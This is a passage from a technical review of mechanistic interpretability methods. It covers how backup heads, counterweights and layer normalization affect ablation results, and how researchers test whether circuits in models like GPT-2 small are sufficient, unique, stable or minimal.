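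Outside this one circuit, the evidence for the method is weaker. No other circuit has documented backups to check against, so Gong and colleagues compared the scores with how much each head contributed to the repair, in 12 test cases covering four mechanisms. The correlation was positive in 11 cases, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, they also ablated the selected heads together with the main induction heads. This did more damage than ablating random heads in every model, 6.7 times as much on average, but an attribution method that uses only the intact model did about as well, at 6.9 times.

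### What the intact model can hide

Gong and colleagues also prove that a fully dormant backup can be impossible to tell from an irrelevant component by examining each one in the intact model. Their proof constructs a small example. Let $q$ be 1 when the primary set is present and 0 when it is removed. Component $b$ is a backup and component $n$ is irrelevant. Both have an activation of 1, which ablation sets to 0. The logits are

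$$z = z_{\text{base}} + [\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,]\,w,$$

where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$, and $w$ is the direction in which the primary set pushes the logits. The activation of $n$ doesn't appear at all.

While the primary set is present, $q = 1$ and the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is, so ablating $b$ changes nothing and the gradient with respect to $a_b$ is zero. The same holds for $n$. The two components also have identical activations, so any score computed from activations, gradients and ablation effects is the same for both. Once the primary set is removed, $q = 0$ and the bracket equals $a_b$. Then $b$ supplies all of $w$, so ablating $b$ removes the behavior, while ablating $n$ still changes nothing.

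The proof shows that such a case is possible, but it doesn't show that trained models contain one. The documented IOI backups aren't fully dormant, since ablating one of them in the intact model lowers the margin by about 0.05 on average.

The proof also covers only scores computed from one component at a time, and comparing components with each other can reveal more. When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by how closely their output strength tracked that of the name movers in the intact model, they recovered the backups with an AUC of 0.93, almost as high as with conditional co-ablation. They argue that the heads chosen this way play a different causal role. Ablating these heads along with the name movers gave margins that differed by 1.79 on average from those after ablating the documented backups. The difference was 0.99 for heads chosen by conditional co-ablation and 1.24 for random heads,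 so neither method reproduced the effect of the documented backups very closely.

### Counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a "backup" component has a fixed response to an earlier component's signal, and that this response is already at work in the intact model. Removing the earlier component therefore doesn't switch the backup on. A counterweight responds negatively to the signal, so its output rises when the signal is removed.

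Testing this requires removing the signal gradually. Ahmad and colleagues gave four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed only in the fact asserted. The models had to answer "True" or "False". In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which the paper calls the core, carried a little over half of the total effect on the verdict. For a core neuron with activation $a$ on a statement and $a'$ on its partner, the paper defines a dose $\lambda$ by setting the activation to

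$$a(\lambda) = \frac{a + a'}{2} + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,(a - a').$$

The neuron has its normal value at $\lambda = 1$ and the value for the opposite statement at $\lambda = -1$. At $\lambda = 0$ it has the midpoint between these two values, which carries no information about which statement is true.

Every ordinary ablation corresponds to some value of $\lambda$, often not the one the researcher intended. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on the true statement and 1 on the false one, and the prompt is the true statement. The midpoint is 2, so $a(\lambda) = 2 + \lambda$. Zero ablation corresponds to $\lambda = -2$, which pushes further toward "False" than the false statement itself does ($\lambda = -1$), while removing the signal only requires $\lambda = 0$.

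For each later component $r$, Ahmad and colleagues measured its contribution to the correct verdict at several doses and fitted a line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

A counterweight has a negative slope $\gamma_r$, while a relay, which passes on the core's signal, has a positive one. For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral 7B, the fit was $E(\lambda) = -0.393 - 0.398\lambda$. The table compares this line with the measurements, averaged over true and false statements.

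| Dose $\lambda$ | Line | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (normal) | −0.79 | −0.76 |
| −1 (opposite statement) | +0.01 | +0.04 |
| −3 | +0.80 | +1.16 |
| −5 | +1.60 | +1.62 |
| −7 | +2.39 | +1.59 |

In the intact model, this neuron works against the correct verdict by about 0.8. At $\lambda = 0$, where the core's signal is gone, the line gives −0.39. An ablation study would count the difference of 0.4 as self-repair, although the neuron still works against the verdict, only less strongly. The line is unreliable beyond $\lambda = -1$, where the measured response first exceeds it and then levels off.

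Of the 81 later components tested, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues describe all 68 as following the line, but their criterion tests only the slope, not how well a line fits. Lines fitted at three doses provide better evidence for linearity. They predicted the contributions at $\lambda = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}$, explaining 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Interpolating between neighboring measurements predicted these points even better, so the response is smooth and roughly straight within this range but has some curvature.

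A component's slope also tends to be larger when its input weights align more closely with the direction in which the core writes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 across the four models. This suggests that a researcher could list likely compensators before ablating anything. But the alignment predicts only the relative size of a slope, not its exact value or sign.

### Are the IOI backups released or recruited?

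Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on IOI in GPT-2 small, so their results can be compared with those of Gong and colleagues on the same circuit. They varied the signal in two of the name movers and measured the ten circuit heads in later layers. Seven had reliable slopes, all of them negative. Head 7 in layer 10, one of the negative name movers, had the steepest slope, at −0.89. The next steepest was −0.13.

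The figures from Gong and colleagues support the idea that released opposition is a large part of the repair. Removing the three name movers took away 2.52 of direct contribution. The contribution of the documented backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68, offsetting 1.11 of the loss. The contribution of the other 133 heads rose from −0.77 to +0.39, offsetting another 1.17. More than half of the repair by attention heads therefore came from these other heads, which on balance had opposed the right name before the removal.

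The backups' own behavior also looks gradual on average, with no sudden jump. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in steps of a quarter, the average damage from ablating one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062, 0.076, 0.090 and 0.104.

But a negative slope only means that a component contributes more when the core's signal is weaker. This is true of a counterweight that opposes the answer and of a backup that already helps a little and then helps more, so the slope doesn't show which account is right. The IOI backups supported the right name even in the intact model, so "counterweight" is a loose description of them.

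Head 6 in layer 10 may be an exception to the linear account. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 after Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, and they present the head as a typical dormant backup. Ahmad and colleagues couldn't distinguish the same head's slope from zero. The results might differ because Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and measured direct effects, while Ahmad and colleagues altered two and measured total effects. The head could also respond only when most of the signal is gone.

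Compensators can also hide one another. Another negative name mover, head 10 in layer 11, had a curved response that a straight line did not fit, because head 7 in layer 10 was absorbing most of the response. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled head 7 together with the name movers, the curve straightened and the slope steepened from −0.07 to −0.27.

### How much of the repair is normalization?

The three studies give very different impressions of how much layer normalization matters.

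| Study | Intervention | What they measured | Role of normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample ablation of single heads on ordinary text | Recovery of the correct token's logit | Possibly 30% of the repair |
| Gong and colleagues | Zero ablation of three name movers on IOI | Growth in the backups' ablation effects | 81% of the growth remained with the scale frozen |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Moving core neurons toward the opposite verdict | Change in one counterweight's contribution, in each of three models | At most 4.5% of the change |

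These figures don't directly contradict one another, because the interventions and the measured quantities differ. Deleting a component tends to shorten the residual stream, which makes the surviving contributions grow. Moving a neuron toward its opposite value doesn't delete it and can lengthen the stream. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this difference and say their low figure doesn't apply to deletion.

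The choice of score probably matters too, because rescaling multiplies whatever it acts on. A 2% change adds 0.30 to a logit of 15 but only 0.05 to a margin of 2.57. For a study that deletes components and tracks a single logit, the 30% figure is the more relevant warning. The practical remedy is to run the ablation twice, once normally and once with the scale frozen at its value in the intact model. On IOI, freezing the scale made the backups easier to identify, raising the AUC of conditional co-ablation to 0.983.

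### Single ablations can mislead more than gradients

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) presents a case in which a model depended much more on redundant parts than in IOI. Ye trained small transformers, each with 20 components, to sort or reverse lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than they had seen. Ye ranked the components by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights and compared this ranking with how much accuracy fell when each one was ablated. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversal but 0.27 for sorting, and it was negative in one of the ten sorting models.

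Ye calls components with large gradients but small ablation effects "gradient bloats". In the sorting models, ablating one of them reduced accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on average, while ablating all of them together reduced it by 43.8 points. Ye describes this as 14 times the damage that the single ablations predict, but that ratio compares the joint damage with the average for *one* component, and the natural prediction would be the sum. Ye counts 35 such attention heads across the ten models. If the joint ablation removed three or four heads per model, the damage was roughly four times the sum.

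The results varied widely between the ten models, which had the same architecture and task and differed only in their random seed. In one model, ablating the components separately slightly improved accuracy on average, but ablating them together reduced it from 73% to zero. In another, the separate ablations reduced accuracy by 9 points each and the joint ablation by only 14, so those components were hardly redundant.

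Ye's joint ablations suggest that the models needed these components as a group. On this reading, the components' high gradient scores were correct and the single ablations were misleading, whereas Ye concludes that the gradient scores overstate their importance. On the sorting task, removing the supposed "bloats" did more damage on average than removing the "hidden heroes", which had low gradient scores. These are four-layer models trained on one task each, so the size of the effect may not carry over to language models.

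### What a small intervention can predict

None of these studies tests a procedure for certifying claims, so the following is an inference from their results. Small interventions are enough to predict what a component will do after a larger one if the component has a standing, linear response to the primary set, but not if it stays inactive until most of the signal is gone.

The step-by-step weakening of the name movers shows how such a prediction would work. The first step raised the average effect of ablating a backup from 0.047 to 0.062. Extrapolating linearly to full removal predicts 0.107, close to the measured 0.104. The same method is less accurate for the overall margin, which fell by 0.081 in the first step. That predicts a total fall of 0.32, but the margin fell by 0.23 in this experiment. The combined effect may not be linear even when the individual responses are close to linear.

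A backup might contribute nothing until the primary signal drops below 30% of its normal strength. Removing 10%, 25% or 50% of the signal would produce no response from the backup, and a researcher would reasonably predict none after full removal. Only removing more than 70% of the signal would reveal the backup.

In the example that Gong and colleagues use for their proof, the threshold is what makes the backup hard to find. The backup is fully dormant in the intact model, but dormancy alone would not hide it from small interventions on the primary set. If $q$ could fall gradually from 1 to 0, the backup's effect would be $(1-q)w$, and removing a tenth of the primary signal would expose a tenth of $w$. Studying the backup alone in the intact model would still not reveal it.

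A claim based on partial interventions should therefore state the range of doses tested and cover only that range. Zero ablation can fall outside that range, as in the example where it corresponded to $\lambda = -2$. A claim about removal should be based on removing the components together. The stronger claim that the behavior can't return requires a blocking set, which is a set of components whose joint removal stops every circuit from producing the behavior.

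### The order of tests

The cheapest tests should come first, because they show whether the later ones are necessary.

1. Choose the primary set, the score and the type of ablation. Compare the fall in the score with the direct effect removed, with normalization running normally and then with its scale frozen.
2. Weaken the primary set in steps down to full removal, and check whether each later component responds in a straight line.
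3. Run conditional co-ablation to rank the candidates. Repeat it with other sets that do similar damage, to confirm that the ranking depends on the components removed.
4. Ablate the primary set again while freezing the top candidates at their intact outputs. Any further damage measures the repair that they carried.
5. Ablate the primary set and the candidates together. Compare the damage with the sum of the separate effects, and with the damage to unrelated text.
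6. Add the confirmed candidates to the primary set and repeat the search until it finds no more.

The clearest sign of a missed backup is that the behavior survives when all the known parts are ablated. In GPT-2 small, ablating all 11 name movers and documented backups cut the IOI margin from 2.57 to 1.27, and the model still scored the right name above the wrong one on 71% of prompts. Something outside those 11 must support about half of the original margin under that ablation.

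Another sign is that freezing components outside the list of backups prevents a lot of repair. With the name movers removed, freezing the eight documented backups lowered the margin by a further 0.57, while freezing eight other heads, chosen by an attribution method, lowered it by 1.36. Counterweights may explain this, since a frozen counterweight keeps opposing the answer as strongly as it did before the name movers were removed.

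Researchers also have reason to keep looking for backups if the response bends as they gradually remove a part, or if removing parts together does much more damage than the sum of their separate effects. They should check individual prompts too. If the average drop is small but some prompts show large drops and others show none, a backup may cover only some of the inputs.

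## Testing whether a circuit is sufficient, and whether it is the only one

Ablating a circuit shows whether the model can produce a behavior without it. In a sufficiency test, the researcher instead keeps the circuit and ablates everything else. If the behavior remains, the circuit can produce it alone. The intact model may still produce the behavior in a different way, and other circuits may also pass the test.

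A common score compares the circuit with two reference points. Let $m(C)$ be the average margin with only circuit $C$ running, $m(G)$ the margin of the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the margin with everything ablated. Then

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)} .$$

For example, a circuit with a margin of 2.9 scores 0.8 if the full model's margin is 3.5 and the fully ablated model's is 0.5. The score can rise above 1 when the circuit leaves out components that oppose the answer. Many studies report accuracy instead. Accuracy is less demanding when the model only has to choose between two answers, because a circuit that preserves a tenth of the margin can still get every prompt right.

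### Whole components or only the chosen connections

Researchers also have to decide which connections to keep when they test a circuit. Suppose an attention head passes its output to 100 later components, and the circuit includes only one of those connections, or edges. In an edge-level evaluation, researchers keep that edge and ablate the other 99. In a source-level evaluation, they keep all 100 because the head belongs to the circuit.

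Bayat Makou and colleagues measured how much this matters on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. They tested a circuit containing only the connections shared by circuits found under five different conditions. Its accuracy was higher with source-level evaluation than with edge-level evaluation, by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 points in the largest (about 97% versus 12%). In the largest model, the source-level score alone would make the circuit look nearly complete.

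The gap would be smaller for a complete circuit. Full circuits in the largest model already reached about 88% accuracy at edge level, so they could gain at most 12 points. Miller and colleagues' re-tests of the IOI circuit also showed that source-level evaluation doesn't always give the higher score. The safest rule is to match the evaluation to the claim. Wang and colleagues kept whole heads, so their 87% supports a claim about the 26 heads but not about particular connections between them.

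### Searching for rival circuits

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, deliberately looked for several circuits that could do the same task. They described GPT-2 small as a network of about 32,500 connections and trained a mask that selects some of them. The mask has an adjustable number $l_e$ for each connection $e$, and the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns this number into a value between 0 and 1 that reflects how strongly training favors keeping the connection. Training minimizes a weighted sum of four penalties. The first penalizes wrong answers from the circuit alone, the second its size, and the third any ability to do the task that remains after removing it. The fourth requires an earlier circuit $R$:

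$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e),$$

where $|E|$ is the number of connections in the model. Reusing a connection from $R$ adds to the penalty, so the search favors other connections that can do the same job. Throughout, Chen and colleagues set every connection outside the circuit to zero.

On IOI, a search that penalized overlap found two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, that each ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. The circuits shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of the 2,351 in either one. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about 46. Without the penalty, two circuits found from different random starting points overlapped by 18.5%. On eight other datasets, pairs found with the penalty overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%.

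The two IOI circuits are less separate than their 4.1% overlap suggests. Of the components that appear in either circuit, 64% appear in both, so the circuits largely connect the same heads and MLP blocks in different ways. They also don't act as backups for each other. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place, along with the rest of the model, yet accuracy falls to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Either the 96 shared connections are essential or the connections outside both circuits interfere with the second circuit. Chen and colleagues argue that both circuits are active when the model runs normally, but a sufficiency test can't establish this because it ablates everything outside the circuit being tested.

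They then repeated the search until they had 20 circuits for IOI, which averaged 929 connections and 99.6% accuracy.

| Circuits found | Connections in every circuit | Connections in at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 918 | 918 |
| 2 | 213 | 1,654 |
| 5 | 41 | 3,399 |
| 10 | 25 | 4,856 |
| 20 | 11 | 7,382 |

The number of connections shared by every circuit can only fall as circuits are added, and the total number covered can only rise, so it helps to compare both with chance. Twenty random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection in common and would together cover about 14,000. Certain connections therefore appear in the real circuits more often than chance would predict. The model still chooses the right name more than 90% of the time when everything except the 11 connections found in every circuit is set to zero.

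### A circuit with three connections

Chen and colleagues searched those 11 connections for the smallest set that still worked and found a chain of three, which runs from the input to the first MLP block, then to head 7 in layer 10, then to the output. With everything else set to zero, the model ranks the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts.

The circuit's structure suggests how so few parts can do the task. Head 7 in layer 10 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the scores of names they read. Where a head reads normally depends on a comparison between two sets of vectors, called queries and keys, but this circuit supplies neither, so the head should read an even average of the whole prompt. The repeated name occurs twice in that average, so the head should lower its score more than the other name's. If this explanation is right, the circuit gets its answers by a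 crude form of counting, while the full model has name movers that pick out one name.

To test whether the full model needs these connections, Chen and colleagues removed them and left everything else running.

| Connections removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

No single connection is essential, but removing two does as much damage as removing all three. The connections form a chain, and removing any one of them breaks it. If the model relied on the chain, removing one connection would do as much damage as removing two. The further drop after the second removal must come from something else, such as disrupting other routes through the same components.

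Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits without any of the three connections. For the whole IOI task, they found none with accuracy above 80%. The search succeeded when they split the prompts by the order of the names and treated each half separately, which they take as evidence that even the three-connection core isn't essential. But splitting the prompts also makes the task easier, because the right name always comes in the same place within each half. A circuit could therefore succeed by position alone, without detecting which name is repeated.

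### What the theorem assumes

Chen and colleagues also prove a theorem about when two very different circuits can make the same predictions. It ignores layer normalization and assumes that each connection makes a roughly additive contribution $J_e(x)$ to the logits $z(x)$ on prompt $x$:

$$z^C(x) \approx z(x) + \sum_{e \in C} J_e(x).$$

The theorem makes three further assumptions. The full model's top token leads every other by at least $\gamma$ on every prompt. Two sets of connections with little overlap have total contributions that differ by at most $\delta$. Each circuit's logits stay within $\delta$ of the full model's, where $\delta < \gamma/2$. Under these assumptions, both circuits make the same predictions as the full model, because moving each logit by at most $\delta$ shrinks the top token's lead by at most $2\delta$, which is less than $\gamma$.

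The theorem thus assumes that two matching sets exist, which is most of what needs to be proved. Chen and colleagues support this assumption by arguing that there are so many possible circuits that two must have nearly the same effect on the outputs. But two circuits can have similar effects without matching the model. The argument also works only for a small number of prompts. It uses a simplified graph in which GPT-2 small has 156 connections, which allows at most $2^{156}$ circuits. It sorts these circuits into bins by their effects, with at least two possible values for each prompt. With 156 prompts there are already at least as many bins as circuits, so no two circuits have to share a bin. The evidence for non-uniqueness therefore comes from the experiments.

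### How much the search itself contributes

Mask training can try very many combinations of components, and some may give the right answers in a way the model never uses. Setting everything else to zero makes this more likely, because it puts the remaining components in a state that never occurs when the model runs normally. Chen and colleagues ran two other discovery methods on IOI that help separate the effect of mask training from the effect of zeroing. ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) works backward through the model and removes each connection whose ablation barely changes the output. Edge Pruning trains a mask but fills the ablated connections with values from an altered prompt.

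| Method | Replacement values | What the circuit must preserve | Average size | In every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | From an altered prompt | All output probabilities | 353 | 174 (49%) |
| ACDC | Zero | All output probabilities | 2,195 | 302 (14%) |
| Edge Pruning | From an altered prompt | All output probabilities | 499 | 226 (45%) |
| Edge Pruning | From an altered prompt | Performance on the task | 320 | 35 (11%) |

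Zero ablation and a narrow training goal each made the circuits much less consistent. The original search for rival circuits used both and also penalized overlap, so its 4.1% is close to a worst case. But the search can't be the whole explanation, because even in the most stable setting, half of an average circuit's connections were missing from at least one run, although the ACDC runs differed only in the order the algorithm considered heads within a layer.

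A useful control would be to run the mask search on a model with random weights. If the search found accurate circuits there too, sufficiency under zero ablation would be weak evidence about what a trained model has learned.

### Seventy-five circuits for copying

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested uniqueness by keeping the task fixed and changing how common the words in the prompts were, without requiring the circuits to differ. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again, after which the model had to produce the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands or from a mixture of them. They ran ACDC on five models under these five conditions, with three independent sets of prompts for each combination, which produced 75 circuits.

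Circuits found on different prompts from the same band had an average overlap of 0.795 in the smallest model but only 0.385 in the largest. Using prompts from different bands reduced the overlap by just a further 0.013 to 0.032. The circuits were still functionally interchangeable. On another set of prompts from the same band, a circuit kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of its accuracy, depending on the model. Adding connections specific to one band to a shared core raised accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on the original band.

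They also tested the models directly by copying the residual stream at the final position from one prompt to another. In the four larger models, the output followed the copied vector at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

These results would mean little if the procedure could not detect a real difference, so Bayat Makou and colleagues tested it on small transformers trained on two rules. One rule required copying from the prompt, the other required recalling a memorized answer, and a cue at the start of each prompt indicated which one applied. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules depended on different groups of components. The circuits for the two rules in those six models overlapped by only 0.21, and the circuits were 99.9% accurate on their own rule but 58% accurate on the other.

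### Is there a stable core?

The two studies seem to disagree about whether different circuits share a core. Chen and colleagues conclude that repeated searches don't converge on a shared core. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the connections present in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the full circuit's accuracy in every model above 70 million parameters. The same held on a second task, subject-verb agreement, where these connections recovered 99.6% to 103.8%.

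Much of the disagreement comes from the definition of a core. If a core includes only connections that appear in every circuit, the copying task has no adequate core in the largest model either, because the connections common to all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy, compared with 71% in the smallest model. This definition excludes any connection that has a substitute, even if most circuits use it.

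Repeated runs of ACDC show which connections that method tends to select, while a search that penalizes overlap shows how different two working circuits can be. The penalty also changes which connections would appear in most runs. A core can therefore be typical of the circuits a method finds without being necessary for the behavior.

The majority core also depends on the type of ablation. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits with resample ablation, and when they used zero ablation, accuracy in the three largest models fell to near chance. They are also more cautious than Chen and colleagues about what explains the variety of circuits. Their evidence shows that discovery is unstable and that several small circuits can pass the same tests. They note that showing the model itself contains independent parallel pathways would require ablating several circuits together.

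### When different inputs need different circuits

In the copying study, circuits from different inputs were interchangeable, but *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) showed that this isn't always so. The paper used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to compare addition with entity binding, a task in which the model has to recall which object is in which box. Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. The table shows the faithfulness score $f$ defined at the start of this section.

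| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition circuit and the entity-binding circuit each fail on the other's task, but the circuit found on a mixture of the two tasks works on both. This mixture circuit largely combines the other two. Of its connections, 28% appear in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2% in neither. A high score therefore doesn't mean that a circuit represents one mechanism.

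The same problem can arise within one task. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, for example by changing the number of people in an IOI sentence, and tested whether a circuit found on one variant worked on another. Across three models, the circuits worked in both directions for only 43 of 136 pairs of variants, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a circuit for recalling the first object in a list scored 0.93 on its own prompts but 0.27 on prompts asking about the eighth object.

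A one-way transfer is hard to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other or the two may only partly overlap. The seven pairs in which transfer failed in both directions give the clearest evidence of different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues propose grouping prompts by their attribution patterns before looking for circuits. This largely separated the two variants in all seven pairs, but for the other pairs it didn't consistently produce more distinct circuits than random grouping did.

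### Certifying that a circuit is stable

If the choice of prompts can change a circuit, it helps to know how much change a result can withstand. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, provide a guarantee of this kind. Their method works with any discovery algorithm:

1. Delete each prompt from the dataset at random with probability $p$.
2. Run the discovery algorithm on the prompts that remain.
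3. Repeat this many times (they used 1,000 runs) and count how often each component or connection appears in the circuit.
4. Certify it as "in" if its true rate of appearing is above a threshold $\tau$, with a statistical allowance for the limited number of runs. Certify it as "out" if its rate of being absent is above $\tau$. Otherwise abstain, which leaves it out of the certified circuit.

The certified radius is the number of edits to the dataset that the result can withstand, where an edit adds, deletes or replaces one prompt:

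$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor .$$

With a threshold of 0.95 and a deletion rate of 0.9,

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log 0.55}{\log 0.9} \right\rfloor = \lfloor 5.67 \rfloor = 5 .$$

To see why, suppose someone replaces five prompts. The random deletion removes all five with probability $0.9^5 = 0.59$, and the algorithm then receives the same input as it would have without the edits, so the edits can affect at most 41% of runs. A connection that appeared in more than 95% of runs must still appear in more than 54%, which is a majority. With six edits, the guaranteed share falls to 48%, which is not.

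By this calculation, five edits can't make most runs exclude a certified connection, but they could lower the share of runs that include it from 95% to just above 54%. Someone who reran the procedure on the edited dataset with the same threshold might then have to abstain. Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit remains unchanged, but their proof covers only the majority decision.

The tests used EAP-IG on GPT-2 small, with 100 prompts per task. For IOI, a threshold of 0.90 and a deletion rate of 0.95 gave a radius of 9. The certified circuit reached 100% accuracy with 12.9% of the model's connections, while EAP-IG alone needed 30%. On a task of choosing a later year, a deletion rate of 0.99 gave a radius of 50, or half the dataset. But at that rate, each run keeps only one prompt on average and has a 37% chance of deleting all 100. A large radius can depend on circuits found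 from very little data.

The certificate guarantees that the algorithm's answer is stable, not that it is correct. An algorithm that returned the same arbitrary connections for every dataset would get unanimous votes and a certificate for all of them. Certification wouldn't remove a systematic error in EAP-IG either. If the dataset mixes two mechanisms, as in the experiment with addition and entity binding, replacing a few prompts would hardly change the mixture, so the method could certify the combined circuit. Anani and colleagues warn against treating a certified circuit as a complete account of the model's behavior.

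### "A sufficient mechanism", seldom "the mechanism"

The wording of a claim should reflect which of these tests the circuit has passed.

| Evidence | Wording it supports |
|---|---|
| The circuit does the task with everything else ablated | "A sufficient circuit", for the stated inputs and type of ablation |
| Different circuits also work on each other's inputs | "One of several interchangeable circuits" |
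| Circuits fail on each other's inputs | "A circuit for these inputs", with a separate claim for each group |
| The circuit has a certified radius | "A stable result of this discovery method", within that number of edits |

Calling a sufficient circuit "a sufficient mechanism" also requires evidence that the intact model uses it. The three-connection circuit, for example, gets most prompts right, but probably not in the way the full model does. Bayat Makou and colleagues came closer to testing whether the model uses a circuit by swapping activations between prompts while the whole model ran.

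Calling a circuit "the mechanism" requires evidence that no substantially different circuit would pass the same tests. Searching for such a circuit and not finding one is some evidence, but only for the method, ablation and inputs that the researcher tried. In the studies above, researchers who looked for alternative circuits usually found them.

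## Naming what the behavior cannot do without

A sufficient circuit may be only one of several, so finding it doesn't show which components the behavior requires. Anyone who wants to remove a behavior, or to claim that it can't return, has to know this. A redundant behavior usually requires a set of components rather than a particular one, because it survives the loss of any single one.

### Why no single part is necessary

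Suppose that a behavior occurs if components A and B both work, or if C works.

| Ablated | Still working | Does the behavior occur? |
|---|---|---|
| A | B, C | Yes |
| B | A, C | Yes |
| C | A, B | Yes |
| A and B | C | Yes |
| A and C | B | No |
| B and C | A | No |

The minimal sufficient sets are {A, B} and {C}. Each set produces the behavior on its own, but no longer does if it loses a member. No single component is necessary, because the behavior continues when any one of them is ablated. To stop it, you have to remove C and at least one of A and B, so the minimal blocking sets are {A, C} and {B, C}.

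Looking for components shared by all the minimal sufficient sets doesn't help either. The sets {A, B} and {C} have none in common, even though removing two components is enough to stop the behavior.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) traces the problem to the counterfactual theory of causation, under which one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. When several similar causes are present at once, the effect still happens if only one is removed, so a test that removes them one at a time misses them all.

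We can also describe the example with logic gates. A and B feed an AND gate, and its output and C feed an OR gate. Ablating connections misses inputs of OR gates, and restoring them misses inputs of AND gates, so *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) proposes running both searches and comparing the results. The paper's analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, so it does not cover nested gates like those in the example.

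Real models also depend on groups of parts that look dispensable individually. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied questions on which an image conflicts with what a model already knows. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 attention heads favored the answer from prior knowledge. Ablating all 21 changed the answer on some examples, and on 85.5% of those examples, no single-head ablation changed it. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

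The paper describes the 21 heads as collectively necessary, but the experiment shows only that removing all of them is enough to change the answers. Removing a smaller group might change the same answers. The heads also don't behave like A, B and C, because ablating a single head lowered the margin by 0.2 to 1.7. Their contributions add up, and the answer changes once enough of them are gone. If the 21 heads contributed equally and removing any seven were enough, there would be 116,280 minimal blocking sets, and it would make little sense to ask which one was necessary.

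Other groups look more like true backups. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear), found three heads that can substitute for one another.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

Researchers often report that a circuit is minimal, which suggests that the model needs every part of it. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish four meanings of the word, using a toy network with two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are each 0 or 1. It has six parts:

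$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = 0 .$$

The symbol $\oplus$ stands for XOR, which gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The network's output is the XOR of all six parts. Identical parts cancel in pairs, so the output is always $x_2$. A circuit is faithful if, without the other parts, it still outputs $x_2$ for every input.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example | Why it isn't minimal in the next sense |
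|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | All six parts | Removing $v_6$ changes nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ | Removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves a faithful circuit |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $\{v_2, v_4\}$ | $\{v_1\}$ is smaller |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | $\{v_1\}$ | |

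The first five parts form a locally minimal circuit, because removing any one of them breaks it, although Hadad and colleagues give them as an example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal. All six parts together form a circuit that is quasi-minimal but not locally minimal.

Even a cardinally minimal circuit can be unnecessary. The toy network can compute its output without $v_1$ by using $v_2$ and $v_4$, just as A and B can replace C. In GPT-2 small, the circuit of three connections gets most IOI prompts right, but removing any one of them from the model barely hurts its performance.

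The three tests that Wang and colleagues introduced with the IOI circuit (faithfulness, completeness and minimality) have a similar gap. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván constructed circuits that pass all three but contain smaller circuits that also pass all three.

### What each search can reach

The kind of minimality a researcher can claim depends on the search. The table gives the number of faithfulness tests for a model with 144 parts, the number of attention heads in GPT-2 small.

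| Search | Procedure | Tests | Guaranteed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Put the parts in order and look for a point where removing one more breaks the circuit | About 8 | Quasi-minimal |
| One greedy pass | Try each part once and remove it if the circuit stays faithful | 144 | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit |
| Repeated greedy passes | Repeat until a whole pass removes nothing | Up to 10,440 | Locally minimal |
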